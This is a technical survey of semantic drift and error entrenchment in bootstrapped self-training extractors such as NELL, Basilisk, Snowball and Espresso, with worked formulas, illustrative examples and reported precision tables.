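# Semantic drift and error entrenchment in bootstrapped never-ending learners

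## How a bootstrapped learner teaches itself

In machine learning, bootstrapping trains a program from a handful of correct examples and a large body of unlabelled data. In each round, the program fits a model to its training set, which at first contains only the examples, then uses the model to label some of the data and adds those labels to the set. The method is a form of self-training, in which a model trains on its own confident predictions, and is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique of the same name. It appeals because it costs less than ordinary supervised learning, which needs people to label many examples of every kind of thing the program should recognise. A project that wants to recognise hundreds of kinds can rarely pay for that. However, after the first round nobody has checked most of the training data, so if the program adds a wrong label, it keeps training on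 that label in later rounds.

The method has been used most in information extraction, which turns ordinary text into lists of facts. Carnegie Mellon University started NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, in January 2010, and it ran the loop over the web for years.

### One round, from four cities

*Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlson, 2010), a doctoral thesis that describes an early prototype of NELL, illustrates the loop with the category City. A person supplies four examples known to be correct, called seeds: Chicago, Pittsburgh, Beijing and Rome.

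The learner first searches its text for the seeds and records the words around them. The sentence "Daley is mayor of Chicago" yields the context "mayor of X", where any noun phrase can fill the gap. A context of this kind is a pattern, and a phrase that the learner assigns to the category is an instance. Most contexts are useless, so the learner has to rank them. Carlson's program scores a pattern $p$ like this:

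$$\text{Precision}(p)=\frac{\sum_{i\in I}\text{count}(i,p)}{\text{count}(p)}$$

Here $I$ is the set of instances accepted so far. The top line counts how often the pattern occurs with one of them, and the bottom line counts how often it occurs at all. With some invented counts, the first round might look like this:

| Pattern | All occurrences | Occurrences with a seed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
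| city square of X | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| mayor of X | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 |
| live in X | 40,000 | 2,000 | 0.05 |

Suppose the learner accepts the top two patterns. It searches the text for them and collects the phrases that fill the gap, such as Lisbon and Nairobi, as candidates. It ranks the candidates by the number of accepted patterns they occur with and promotes the best, meaning that it accepts them and will train on them. Carlson's program promoted at most 100 instances and five patterns per category in each round. It also required an instance to occur with at least two promoted patterns, and a pattern with at least two promoted instances.

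The pattern learner then retrains simply by recounting. The set $I$ now holds six cities instead of four, so the scores change. If Lisbon and Nairobi account for 60 of the "mayor of X" occurrences, that pattern's score rises to 0.36. Contexts that appear beside Lisbon and Nairobi but never appeared beside the four seeds also enter the ranking, and the second round starts from these updated scores.

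In the table, "mayor of X" scores only 0.30 even though it is an excellent pattern for cities. The other 700 occurrences mostly involve cities that are not on the list yet. The formula treats unlisted cities the same as non-cities because the learner has no examples of non-cities.

### Where the loop came from

*Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora* (Hearst, 1992) showed that a few fixed phrasings reliably signal that one thing is a kind of another. A reader who has never seen the term "Bambara ndang" can learn from "the bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang" that it is a kind of bow lute, and so can a program that matches "such as". Hearst found the first patterns by observation, then sketched a five-step procedure for finding more: choose a relation, list some pairs known to stand in it, find where those pairs occur close together, look for what the surrounding text has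 in common, and use any new pattern to gather more pairs. This is a bootstrapping loop, though Hearst didn't call it one and worked through it by hand, one pair at a time. The pair "England" and "country" led to two new patterns, and "tank" and "vehicle" led to another.

She did not automate the procedure. Her main reason was that the fourth step, deriving a reliable pattern from shared contexts, was "underdetermined". The procedure had little success with the part-whole relation because the patterns it found also expressed other relations.

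When the patterns are fixed, an error doesn't spread. Carlson gives the sentence "There are numerous problems in cities, such as pollution, crime, and poverty", from which a "cities, such as X" pattern extracts pollution as a city. In Hearst's system that would be one wrong entry, but a bootstrapped learner would add pollution to its examples of cities and then search for contexts in which the word occurs.

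Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995) describes a program that learns from its own labels on a different task, deciding which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence uses. Its worked example has 7,538 occurrences of "plant". The program starts with two seed words, labelling the 82 occurrences near "life" as the living sense and the 106 near "manufacturing" as the factory sense, which leaves 98% unlabelled. From the labelled occurrences it learns more clues, such as "animal" for the living sense and "equipment" for the factory sense. It ranks the clues by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two senses when the clue is present. The program then classifies all the occurrences, using only the strongest clue in each case, adds those that pass a probability threshold to the training set, and relearns the list of clues. It repeats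 this until the set of unlabelled occurrences stops changing.

Yarowsky reported accuracy above 96% and called the procedure self-correcting. Part of the correction relied on the fact that writers seldom use a word in two senses in one document. In 37,232 hand-labelled examples, a word that occurred more than once in a document had that document's majority sense 99.8% of the time. So the program could extend a label to the word's other occurrences in the same document, or change a label that differed from most of the others there. By the end, clues such as "plant growth" had replaced the seed words at the top of the list. Yarowsky counted this as a strength, because a misleading seed need not do lasting harm if most of the seeds are consistent with each other.

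The result is good, but the task suited the method. Nearly every use of "plant" had one of two senses, so any evidence for one was evidence against the other, whereas the city learner has no such rival category.

*Extracting Patterns and Relations from the World Wide Web* (Brin, 1999), a 1998 workshop paper, extended the loop to web pages and to pairs of items. Its system, DIPRE (Dual Iterative Pattern Relation Expansion), started with a small set of authors and their books, including Isaac Asimov and *The Robots of Dawn*. As Carlson describes it, the system learned page-specific templates. On one page of Hugo Award winners, the template was a title in italics followed by "by", a name and an opening bracket, which identified a book and its author. The new pairs then led to new pages and new templates. Also in 1998, other researchers proposed co-training, in which two models with different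 information about the same items supply labels for each other.

### Many categories fit the same seeds

Hearst's word for the central difficulty was "underdetermined", and Carlson's thesis described much the same problem eighteen years later. A few seeds are consistent with many categories, most of them wrong. Chicago, Pittsburgh, Beijing and Rome are cities, but they are also places where people live, as are California and Europe. The phrase "live in X" occurs frequently with all four seeds, and the seeds give no reason to reject it.

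In the invented table, that pattern ranks last with 0.05, so the learner would not add it at first. But a learner that can add five patterns every round will run out of specific ones and, unless another rule stops it, eventually add general ones like this.

Carlson also ran the experiment on real text, with the category Country and fifteen seeds, from Austria and Brasil to Togo and the United States. He kept the five patterns that occurred with at least two seeds and had the highest share of their occurrences with seeds:

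- war with X
- ambassador to X
- war in X
- occupation of X
- invasion of X

Each of the five patterns is a sensible thing to say about a country. Together, though, they describe something closer to "place that armies fight over", and the phrases they extracted included North Africa, planet Earth and Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone. Freetown occurred with four of the five patterns, so a rule that ranks candidates by how many patterns extract them would have placed it near the top. These errors appeared in the first round, even though all fifteen seeds were correct.

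More seeds help only up to a point, and which seeds a person picks can matter as much as how many. Carlson cites a 2009 study by Pantel and colleagues that expanded sets of words from examples, using similarity of context rather than a bootstrapping loop. They found that 5 to 20 seeds did much better than two, but that going past 20 brought in no further correct instances. Different random choices of the same number of seeds also gave widely different results.

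### Drift and entrenchment

Semantic drift occurs when a learned category moves away from the meaning of its seeds over successive rounds. In *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*, Murphy and Curran describe how it can start when the learner accepts either a term whose usual meaning lies outside the category or a context that fits too many kinds of thing. In both cases, they write, "erroneous terms or contexts infect the semantic class". If the category City comes to contain states, regions and continents, it now means something like "place", even though its label hasn't changed.

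In error entrenchment, an accepted error helps to produce further errors that then appear to support it, so it becomes hard to remove. Suppose the city learner has promoted "live in X" and "travel to X", and through them added California and Europe to $I$. The learner would not have promoted the context "northern X" from the seeds alone, but that context occurs often with California and Europe, so its score jumps and the learner promotes it. Three patterns now support California instead of two. The learner promoted the third only because California and Europe were already in $I$, but a count of supporting patterns does not show that. The score of "live in X" also rises, because its many occurrences with California and Europe now count as hits.

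Semantic drift and error entrenchment usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A category may hold a single stubborn falsehood and otherwise keep its meaning, as when NELL classified a kind of Internet cookie as a baked good. A category may also drift far from its original meaning through hundreds of weakly supported instances, any one of which would be easy to delete. The difference matters for repair. Deleting California from the city category does little if the pattern "northern X" remains and extracts it again in the next round, and deleting both does little if the learner still has no way to tell a city from a region.

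### NELL in outline

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, designed NELL to run indefinitely and do two tasks each day. It had to extract more facts from the web into a growing knowledge base, and it had to learn to read better than the day before, so that it could extract more facts from the same text with fewer mistakes. People supplied an ontology, which listed the categories and relations to fill and the links between them. In the first published run it held 123 categories, such as city and sports team, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. Each category and relation came with 10 to 15 seed examples. The text was 500 million English web pages, which gave the pattern learner two billion sentences. The pattern learner and several other components proposed candidate facts. A separate program promoted the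 best-supported candidates to beliefs, and the components then retrained on those beliefs. By the time of Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Never-Ending Learning*, the ontology had grown to 293 categories and 461 relations, and the collection to 1.233 billion pages. The researchers bet that the web states many facts many times in different ways, and that this redundancy would limit the learner's errors.

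### Precision, overall and at the edge

Precision is the share of accepted items that are correct. If a learner has accepted 1,000 items as cities and 900 of them are cities, its precision is 90%. Precision doesn't measure how many cities the learner missed, and someone outside the loop has to judge which items are correct. Carlson's pattern score is also called precision, but it measures agreement with the learner's own list. When the learner adds California to its list of cities, the score of "live in X" rises, even though the pattern is no better at finding cities.

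For a learner that runs in rounds, one has to ask which items the figure covers. If round $t$ adds $n_t$ items with precision $p_t$, the precision of everything accepted so far is a weighted average:

$$P_{\text{all}}=\frac{\sum_t n_t\,p_t}{\sum_t n_t}$$

If a learner adds three batches of 1,000 items with precisions of 90%, 50% and 10%, its overall precision is 50%, but 90% of the newest items are wrong, and the next round will train on them. Overall precision lags because it still includes the good early batches, so a decline shows first in the latest batch. Carlson and colleagues published both overall and latest-batch precision for NELL's first run, and the latest additions were clearly worse than the whole.

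Lower precision in the newest batch can have causes other than drift. Carlson and colleagues attribute NELL's decline partly to the order in which it learns, since the easiest facts come first and later ones need better extractors to reach the same precision. They attribute the rest to mistakes that taught the system to make more mistakes. Telling these causes apart requires reading the errors as well as counting them. If 40% of a batch of "cities" is wrong, garbled phrases suggest noisy extraction, while states and continents suggest that the category has drifted.

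## How drift begins in word lists and extraction patterns

The first wrong entries on a learned list mostly come from words with two meanings, patterns that are too general, phrases that software has cut in the wrong place, and spam. Extraction systems built between 1999 and 2006 stopped some of these errors much better than others.

### Words with two meanings

McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, give the example of a list of female first names that drifts into flowers after the learner extracts Iris and Rose. Suppose the seeds are Mary, Helen and Susan, and in the first round the pattern "her sister X" brings in Iris and Rose. Both are female names, so anyone who checked the list at that point would find no errors. But if the learner ignores capital letters, it now counts every "rose" and "iris" on gardening pages as a female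 name. In the second round, the pattern "X petals" occurs with two accepted names, so the learner accepts the pattern and adds tulip and orchid.

Sometimes the subject of the texts creates the double meaning. In *Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping*, Riloff and Jones (1999) tried to learn words for vehicles from news articles about terrorism. The resulting lists closely resembled their lists of weapons, because the vehicles in those articles were often car bombs or fighter planes. They concluded that treating vehicles as weapons usually made sense in that domain. Whether this counts as drift therefore depends on what the list is for.

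### Patterns that are too general

Riloff and Jones also traced five rounds of a run in which a general pattern did the damage. They wanted locations from 1,500 of the terrorism articles, most of them about Latin America, and started from ten seeds, including Bolivia, Guatemala, city and region. In each round their program picked the best pattern it hadn't yet used and added everything that pattern extracted to the list. It scored a pattern $p$ like this:

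$$\text{score}(p)=\frac{F}{N}\,\log_2 F$$

$N$ is the number of different phrases the pattern extracts, and $F$ is the number of those already on the list. The fraction favors reliable patterns, and the logarithm favors patterns that find many members. A phrase also counted toward $F$ if it ended in a listed entry, so "central mountain region" counted because "region" was a seed.

In the fifth round, the pattern "shot in X" scored highest, at 0.97, with $F=5$ and $N=12$. It added the town of Jauja and "central square", but also "head", "back", "left side", "air" and "clash".

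The trace stops there, but the formula shows what could happen next. Suppose "wounded in X" extracts six phrases: city, head, back, left side, leg and chest. Before the fifth round, only "city" is on the list, so $F$ is 1 and the score is zero, because log 1 is zero. After the fifth round, head, back and left side are also on the list, so $F$ is 4 and the score rises to 1.33, which is higher than the score of "shot in X" when the program picked it. If the program picks "wounded in X" next, it will add leg and chest as locations too.

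Carlson's five patterns for Country, such as "war with X", were also too general. North Africa and planet Earth each occurred with three of them, so requiring two patterns per instance would not have excluded either. He got better patterns from the same text by discarding those that occurred very often with known members of rival categories. The top five were then "nations like X", "countries other than X", "country like X", "nations such as X" and "countries, like X".

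These patterns probably ranked lower at first because most of the countries they introduce were not seeds. "Mayor of X" scored only 0.30 in the invented example of cities for the same reason. By contrast, Iraq and Germany were seeds, and could account for many of the occurrences of "war with X".

### Phrases cut in the wrong place

Before a learner can extract a phrase, software has to identify where the phrase starts and ends. "Procter and Gamble" is one company, but "Boston and Chicago" is two cities. Carlson told such cases apart with statistical tests of how strongly the words go together.

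Without a test like that, the learner extracts a company named Procter from "companies acquired by Procter and Gamble". The full name is unambiguous, but "Procter" is also a surname, so a context such as "Dr. X" gains support in the next round and the learner starts adding doctors to its list of companies.

Software can also mislabel parts of speech. Carlson prints four randomly chosen sentences from his corpus, and at least three contain a labelling or splitting mistake. In one, about people who "were also forbidden from harvesting right to the very edge of their fields", the software labelled "right" as a noun. A crop learner that had promoted the pattern "harvesting X" could therefore extract "right". If the learner accepted it, the word would count in favour of contexts such as "the X to vote" in the next round.

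Requiring a second pattern should prevent most mistakes of this kind, because "right" is unlikely to appear as the object of another farming verb. It helps less with "Procter", because the company's name can be cut short in the same way wherever it appears.

### Spam and template pages

Suppose a travel site generates thousands of pages from one sentence, "Book cheap hotels in X and compare flights to X", replacing X with popular search terms. Many of those terms are cities, so "cheap hotels in X" and "compare flights to X" both score well in the first round. Both also extract "ringtones", which passes a test requiring two patterns even though both patterns come from the same sentence. In the second round, "ringtones" and similar terms lead the learner to add the pattern "free X for your phone", which extracts "wallpapers" and "screensavers".

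Carlson started from 200 million web pages and removed spam and adult content with a list of forbidden words. He also deleted duplicate sentences, because sentences from site templates can recur often enough to skew the results. After further filters, such as dropping sentences without a verb, about 514 million sentences remained. Deleting duplicates wouldn't remove the invented travel site, since each search term makes a new sentence. The formula that Riloff and Jones used has the same weakness. It counts different phrases rather than occurrences, so copies add nothing to a pattern's score, but a template with many different fillers still scores well.

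### Keeping only the best five

The program that chose "shot in X" had no way to remove an entry once it was on the list. Riloff and Jones therefore put a second loop around the first. The inner loop ran as before, normally until it had ten patterns that each extracted something new. It stopped early if the best remaining pattern scored below 0.7, and continued past ten as long as the best scored above 1.8. The outer loop then ranked the new phrases by how many of the chosen patterns had extracted each one, using the pattern scores mainly to break ties. It kept the top five, discarded the other new phrases and all the patterns, and restarted the inner loop from the seeds plus the phrases it had kept so far.

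Under this scheme, "head" does lasting harm only if it ranks among the best five, which normally requires support from several patterns. The choice of patterns also improved. After 50 outer rounds, the top five location patterns, which included "living in X" and "traveled to X", extracted 79 different phrases, compared with 30 for the top five from the inner loop alone. "Living in X" is nearly the same as the pattern that ruins a list of cities, but it works well here because the location category is broad enough to include states and continents.

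Riloff and Jones published running totals every ten rounds. Subtracting each total from the next gives the precision of each new batch:

| Category and text | Rounds 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, web pages | 78% | 82% | 42% | 28% | 21% | 46% |
| Locations, web pages | 92% | 84% | 82% | 68% | 56% | 76% |
| Job titles, web pages | 71% | 82% | 46% | 30% | 12% | 46% |
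| Locations, terrorism news | 64% | 68% | 68% | 54% | 62% | 63% |
| Weapons, terrorism news | 70% | 74% | 34% | 32% | 46% | 51% |

So keeping the best five delayed the decline without preventing it. Of the last 50 job titles, 44 were wrong.

Some of that decline may come from running out of correct phrases rather than from drift. Thelen and Riloff (2002), in *A Bootstrapping Method for Learning Semantic Lexicons using Extraction Pattern Contexts*, labelled the extracted nouns in a slightly larger set of the same terrorism articles and counted 1,018 locations but only 147 weapons. A program that must add as many as five phrases every round will run out of weapons long before locations, and precision for locations in the terrorism articles hardly fell.

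### Basilisk's use of all the patterns

Thelen and Riloff's program, Basilisk, needs only one loop. It uses the same formula to select the 20 best patterns and takes the main noun of every phrase they extract as a candidate. But it scores each candidate using every pattern in the corpus that extracts it, including those outside the top 20.

Their first version averaged the number of known members that these patterns extract. In their example, three patterns extract "Peru", and those patterns extract two, three and two known locations, so Peru scores 2.3. The trouble is that one prolific pattern can distort an average. If ten patterns extract a word, and nine of them extract no known location while the tenth extracts 50, the word scores 5 and outranks Peru. They therefore averaged logarithms instead:

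$$\text{AvgLog}(w)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\log_2(F_j+1)$$

Here $P$ is the number of patterns that extract the word $w$, and $F_j$ is the number of known members that pattern $j$ extracts. Peru now scores 1.72 and the other word 0.57. This should also give a low score to a word like "head", because it occurs in many contexts where no location ever appears, and each of those contexts lowers its average.

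Basilisk adds the five best words in each round and enlarges its pool of patterns by one. If the pool were fixed, even a perfect learner would eventually collect every true member that those patterns extract and have only wrong words left to choose from. But enlarging the pool means Basilisk has to admit lower-ranked patterns as it goes on.

When each program learned one category at a time, 79.5% of Basilisk's first 1,000 words for humans were correct, against 27.8% for a reimplementation of the method from 1999. For locations the figures were 53.2% and 31.0%. An improved version, in which six categories competed for words, gave these results:

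| Words learned | Rounds | Humans | Locations | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 42.0% |
| 200 | 40 | 86.5% | 87.5% | 31.0% |
| 500 | 100 | 86.2% | 74.2% | 17.0% |
| 800 | 160 | 85.1% | 63.6% | 11.0% |

Basilisk scored low on weapons partly because the collection contained only 147 weapon nouns, so no program could exceed 18% over 800 words. Basilisk found 88 of them. Scarcity explains less of its error on locations, because fewer than half of the words it added between the 500th and the 800th were locations, even though it had still not found about half of the true ones.

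Figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. The original program got 101 of its first 194 weapon entries right in 1999, while the reimplementation got 24 of its first 200 right. Thelen and Riloff attribute such differences to what counts as an entry. The original program learned whole phrases, so "high-power bombs" and "incendiary bombs" counted as two successes, while the reimplementation learned single nouns.

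### Snowball's check against known facts

None of the scores so far can tell a wrong extraction from a correct new one. Agichtein and Gravano (2000), in *Snowball*, avoided this problem by choosing a relation with only one right answer per item. Their system learned where organisations have their headquarters, starting from five pairs such as Microsoft and Redmond. If a pattern pairs Microsoft with any other city, it has made an error. A pattern's confidence is therefore

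$$\text{Conf}(P)=\frac{\text{positive}}{\text{positive}+\text{negative}}$$

where a positive match agrees with a stored headquarters and a negative one conflicts with it. An organisation that the system doesn't know yet counts as neither.

One example is a pattern that matches an organisation, a comma and a place. It correctly extracts "Exxon, Irving" and "Intel, Santa Clara", but it also matches "invest in Microsoft, New York-based analyst Jane Smith said" and wrongly pairs Microsoft with New York. Two of the three matches are correct, so the pattern's confidence is 0.67.

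The confidence of an extracted pair $T$ combines the patterns that found it:

$$\text{Conf}(T)=1-\prod_i\bigl(1-\text{Conf}(P_i)\cdot\text{Match}_i\bigr)$$

$\text{Match}_i$ measures how closely the text fits pattern $i$. Snowball reuses a pair as a seed only if the pair's confidence exceeds 0.8. If the text fits perfectly, one pattern with a confidence of 0.67 isn't enough, but two such patterns give the pair a confidence of 0.89. The formula assumes that the patterns make independent errors, so it counts two patterns that fail for the same reason as separate evidence.

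The check also relies on the stored facts, so if Snowball stores the wrong city for a company, it gives a negative mark to every pattern that later finds the right one. Agichtein and Gravano added that they did not yet know how to extend the method to relations without a single right answer, which include ordinary category membership.

Agichtein and Gravano ran Snowball for three rounds on 142,000 newspaper articles. Its precision and recall (the share of true pairs it found) stayed stable. Their adaptation of Brin's DIPRE, which reused every pair it extracted, quickly got worse. Three rounds is a short run, though, since Riloff and Jones saw little decline in their first twenty rounds.

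In a manual check of 100 pairs from the unfiltered output, 52 were correct. Of the 48 errors, 41 involved something that was not an organisation, 6 involved a mislabelled place, and one paired a real organisation with a real but wrong place. Almost all the errors therefore came from the software that labels names, and few came from the patterns. Among pairs with a confidence of at least 0.8, 93 of 100 were correct.

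### Espresso and generic patterns

The pattern "X of Y" extracts part-whole pairs such as "wheel of the car", but also mistakes such as "house of representatives". Earlier systems with little supervision mostly ignored such generic patterns. In *Espresso*, Pantel and Pennacchiotti (2006) tried to use them and filter out the mistakes.

Espresso first gives each pattern $p$ a reliability:

$$r(p)=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{\text{pmi}(i,p)}{\max_{\text{pmi}}}\;r(i)$$

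$I$ is the set of input pairs, and pmi, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often a pair and a pattern occur together than chance would predict. Dividing pmi by its maximum keeps the scale between 0 and 1. The reliability of a pair, $r(i)$, is calculated the same way, with patterns and pairs swapped, and every seed has a reliability of 1. Because the two reliabilities depend on each other, a false pair that scores well raises the reliability of the patterns that extract it. Repeating the calculation amounts to multiplying repeatedly by a matrix.

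Espresso treats a pattern as generic if it extracts more than ten times as many pairs as the reliable patterns accepted earlier. It then uses Google to estimate how strongly each of those pairs is associated with reliable patterns such as "X consists of Y", and rejects pairs below a threshold. This assumes that a true pair will appear in at least one reliable pattern somewhere on the web.

Each round adds one pattern and passes on the 200 best pairs. The loop stops at five patterns, or sooner if the average pattern score drops by more than half. Pantel and Pennacchiotti measured precision on the finished lists, not after each round. On news text, generic patterns increased the number of part-whole pairs from 132 to 87,203, while precision fell only from 80% to 69.9%. For the "is a" relation on the same text, however, precision fell from 73% to 36.2%, and wrong pairs from "X is a Y" appeared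 even near the top of the filter's ranking.

They report an average loss below 10%, though the simple average over their seven tests is about 11 percentage points. Each test sampled only 20 or 50 pairs, so each figure is uncertain by 10 to 15 points either way. They chose the threshold by inspecting a few instances by hand, so the filter was not fully automatic.

### How much the seeds decide

All four systems were tested with one set of seeds for each category or relation. McIntosh and Curran measured how much the choice of seeds matters. They compared Basilisk with their own program, WMEB (Weighted Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping), on ten biomedical categories, such as diseases, drugs and antibodies, using text from about 16 million research abstracts. Each category had five hand-picked seeds. They then ran both programs on ten random sets of seeds, drawn from terms that at least one program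 had already extracted and human judges had marked correct.

The table gives precision on the first 100 terms, averaged over the ten categories:

| Program | Hand-picked seeds | Random seeds, average | Random seeds, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basilisk | 80.5% | 68.3% | 58.3% to 78.8% |
| WMEB | 88.1% | 87.1% | 79.3% to 93.5% |

Changing only the seeds moved Basilisk's result by 20 points, even though every seed was correct. The swing within a single category is probably larger, since this result is an average over ten categories. The lists themselves differed even more, with any two of Basilisk's lists for the same category sharing, on average, only 18% of their first 100 terms, compared with 44% for WMEB. A seed set's result in one program was also a poor predictor of its result in the other ($R^2=0.13$, where 1 would be perfect prediction).

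WMEB leads Basilisk by 7.6 points with the hand-picked seeds and by an average of 18.8 with random seeds. Testing only the hand-picked seeds would have identified the better program but understated its average lead by more than half. When McIntosh and Curran drew seeds from terms that only one of the programs had found, the two programs' ranges overlapped. Basilisk's best result was 83.5% and WMEB's worst was 82.4%, so an unlucky choice of seeds could have reversed the ranking.

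This makes a lead of five or ten points on one set of seeds weak evidence that one extractor is better than another. Basilisk's lead of more than 50 points over the older method in the "human" category is much harder to attribute to luck.

Testing only with hand-picked seeds can also hide later drift. Over the first 100 terms, WMEB did about as well with random seeds as with hand-picked ones. For terms 401 to 600, its precision was 82.3% with the hand-picked seeds but averaged 66.8% with the random sets, the best of which reached 74.5%. McIntosh and Curran recommended averaging results over many random sets of seeds. They also combined the lists that different sets produced to counter drift.

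## Why repeated rounds depend less and less on the seeds

Well-chosen seeds help keep a learner on course, but only for a while. Komachi, Kudo and colleagues (2008) showed in *Graph-based Analysis of Semantic Drift in Espresso-like Bootstrapping Algorithms* that in a simplified version of Espresso, the influence of the seeds fades until the ranking no longer depends on them. Komachi's doctoral thesis, *Graph-Theoretic Approaches to Minimally-Supervised Natural Language Learning* (2010), explains the analysis at greater length and adds experiments.

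### One round as a matrix multiplication

Let $M$ be a matrix with one row for each pattern and one column for each instance. Each entry measures how strongly the pattern and the instance are associated. Espresso uses scaled pointwise mutual information, but the mechanism is easier to see if an entry is 1 when the two occur together and 0 when they don't. A vector $i$ holds the score of every instance, which starts at 1 for seeds and 0 for all others.

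In each round, a pattern's score becomes the sum of the scores of the instances it matches, and an instance's score then becomes the sum of the scores of the patterns that match it:

$$p = M\,i,\qquad i_{\text{new}} = M^{T}p = M^{T}M\,i$$

$M^T$ is $M$ with its rows and columns swapped. Espresso also divides by the number of instances and patterns, but this shrinks every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Ignoring that scaling, the scores after $n$ rounds are

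$$i_n=(M^{T}M)^n\,i_0$$

Suppose a learner looking for cities starts from Chicago alone. In its text, "mayor of X" matches Chicago and Luxembourg, "ambassador to X" matches Luxembourg, France and Peru, and "president of X" matches France and Peru. With the columns in the order Chicago, Luxembourg, France, Peru, the matrices are

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=M^{T}M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&2&1&1\\0&1&2&2\\0&1&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

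Each entry of $A$ counts the patterns that two instances share. Multiplying by $A$ once per round gives these scores:

| Round | Chicago (a) | Luxembourg (b) | France (c) | Peru (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 39 | 38 | 38 |
| 5 | 54 | 169 | 191 | 191 |

In the first round, only "mayor of X" has a score, which it passes to Chicago and Luxembourg. In the second, "ambassador to X" gains a point from Luxembourg and passes it on to France and Peru. The seed ranks last by the third round, and France and Peru lead by the fifth.

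The drift begins with a correct entry, Luxembourg, which is both a city and a country. Chicago's score falls behind because only one pattern matches it, whereas France and Peru share two patterns and keep raising each other's scores.

### The ranking that every seed leads to

An eigenvector of $A$ is a set of scores that multiplication by $A$ rescales without changing their proportions. The factor by which it rescales them is the eigenvalue. Because $A$ is symmetric, any starting vector can be written as a sum of eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in amounts $c_1, c_2, \dots$, and $n$ rounds then give

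$$A^n i_0 = c_1\lambda_1^n v_1 + c_2\lambda_2^n v_2 + \cdots$$

The term with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, grows fastest, and the other terms eventually become negligible in comparison. The seeds determine the amounts $c_1, c_2, \dots$, but by then only $c_1$ matters, and it multiplies every instance's score equally. The instances are therefore ranked by their entries in the eigenvector of $\lambda_1$, the principal eigenvector $v_1$, whatever the seeds were.

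In the example, the two largest eigenvalues are 4.79 and 2, so the size of the second term relative to the first is multiplied by $2/4.79$, or about 0.42, in every round. The principal eigenvector has the proportions 0.21, 0.79, 1 and 1. If the learner starts from France instead, it reaches (7, 31, 42, 42) after three rounds, and the proportions of that vector, 0.17, 0.74, 1 and 1, are already close to those of the eigenvector. A learner that starts from Chicago takes longer to approach them.

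The argument requires a connected graph, in which a chain of shared patterns links every instance to every other. If no such chain linked cities to countries, no score could pass between them. But a generic pattern such as "live in X" connects many instances, so categories are unlikely to be disconnected in a large collection of text.

The same calculation was already known from web search. Kleinberg's *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* proposed an algorithm, now called HITS, that gives each web page two scores. A page has a high authority score if good hubs link to it, and a high hub score if it links to good authorities. If patterns are treated as hubs and instances as authorities, simplified Espresso converges to the HITS authority ranking. HITS starts with equal scores for all pages, so simplified Espresso, if run long enough, produces a ranking it could have computed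 without any seeds.

Search researchers had met the same failure, which they called topic drift. In *Exploring Multiple Communities with Kernel-Based Link Analysis*, Ito, Shimbo and colleagues describe how HITS gives its highest scores to pages in the dominant community of a graph, even if the user asked about something else.

### What the simplification leaves out

Real Espresso keeps only the best patterns and instances in each round, sets the other scores to zero, and has a stopping rule. The simplified version keeps every instance and runs until the scores settle. It also doesn't promote instances permanently, so a seed can lose its place, as Chicago did. In a learner with permanent promotion, the seeds stay on the list but become a small part of it. If Basilisk starts with ten seeds and adds five words per round, the seeds make up 2% of the list after 100 rounds.

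The proof doesn't cover the full algorithm, because filtering changes which matrix entries count in each round. Komachi therefore tested both versions on word-sense disambiguation, using the word "bank" in the public benchmark Senseval-3, which has 394 occurrences of the word labelled with ten senses. Each occurrence is an instance, and the words around it are its patterns. The program used each test occurrence in turn as the only seed, ranked the other occurrences, and predicted the majority sense among the top-ranked training examples.

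After nine rounds, simplified Espresso predicted the most frequent sense for every occurrence, whichever occurrence it had started from. Full Espresso kept only the 20 best patterns and 100 best instances at first, then raised those limits by one pattern and 100 instances each round. It converged in the 20th round with 77.3% accuracy, ten percentage points better than always guessing the most frequent sense.

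But accuracy had been falling since the seventh round. At that point Espresso correctly identified 67.4% of the occurrences with less frequent senses, but at convergence it identified 30.2%. Over the same rounds, its score on the most frequent sense rose from 94.4% to 100%. So the filters slowed the drift toward the most frequent sense but didn't stop it. Stopping at the seventh round would have avoided most of the damage, but Komachi found that round by checking accuracy against the correct answers, which a learner working on new text doesn't have.

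Komachi also suggests that drift may not occur in relation extraction, where patterns are less ambiguous and the graph is sparser. Espresso was designed for that task, so the results for "bank" probably overstate how readily it drifts there.

### Two ways to keep the seeds in view

Instead of running more rounds and hoping to stop in time, a program can add up the results of all rounds and give later ones less weight. The von Neumann kernel does this:

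$$K_\alpha=A+\alpha A^2+\alpha^2A^3+\cdots=A(I-\alpha A)^{-1},\qquad 0\le\alpha<\frac{1}{\lambda_1}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix. Each seed's column gives every instance's score relative to that seed, and the columns can be added if there are several seeds. When $\alpha$ is zero, only direct sharing of patterns counts. As $\alpha$ approaches its upper limit, long chains dominate and the ranking approaches that of HITS.

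Ito and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 2,280 research papers about language processing, using citations in place of patterns. They ranked the papers by their relation to one called "Empirical studies in discourse". That paper came first when $\alpha$ was 0.1% of its limit, followed by six papers that others had cited alongside it. When $\alpha$ was 95% of the limit, it fell to sixth, and a paper about the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text, came first. HITS ranked that same paper first in the whole network.

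The von Neumann kernel reduces the weight of long chains but does nothing specific about instances with a high degree, meaning those that share many patterns with others. The regularized Laplacian does. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the degrees, which are the row sums of $A$, then

$$L=I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2},\qquad R_\alpha=(I+\alpha L)^{-1}$$

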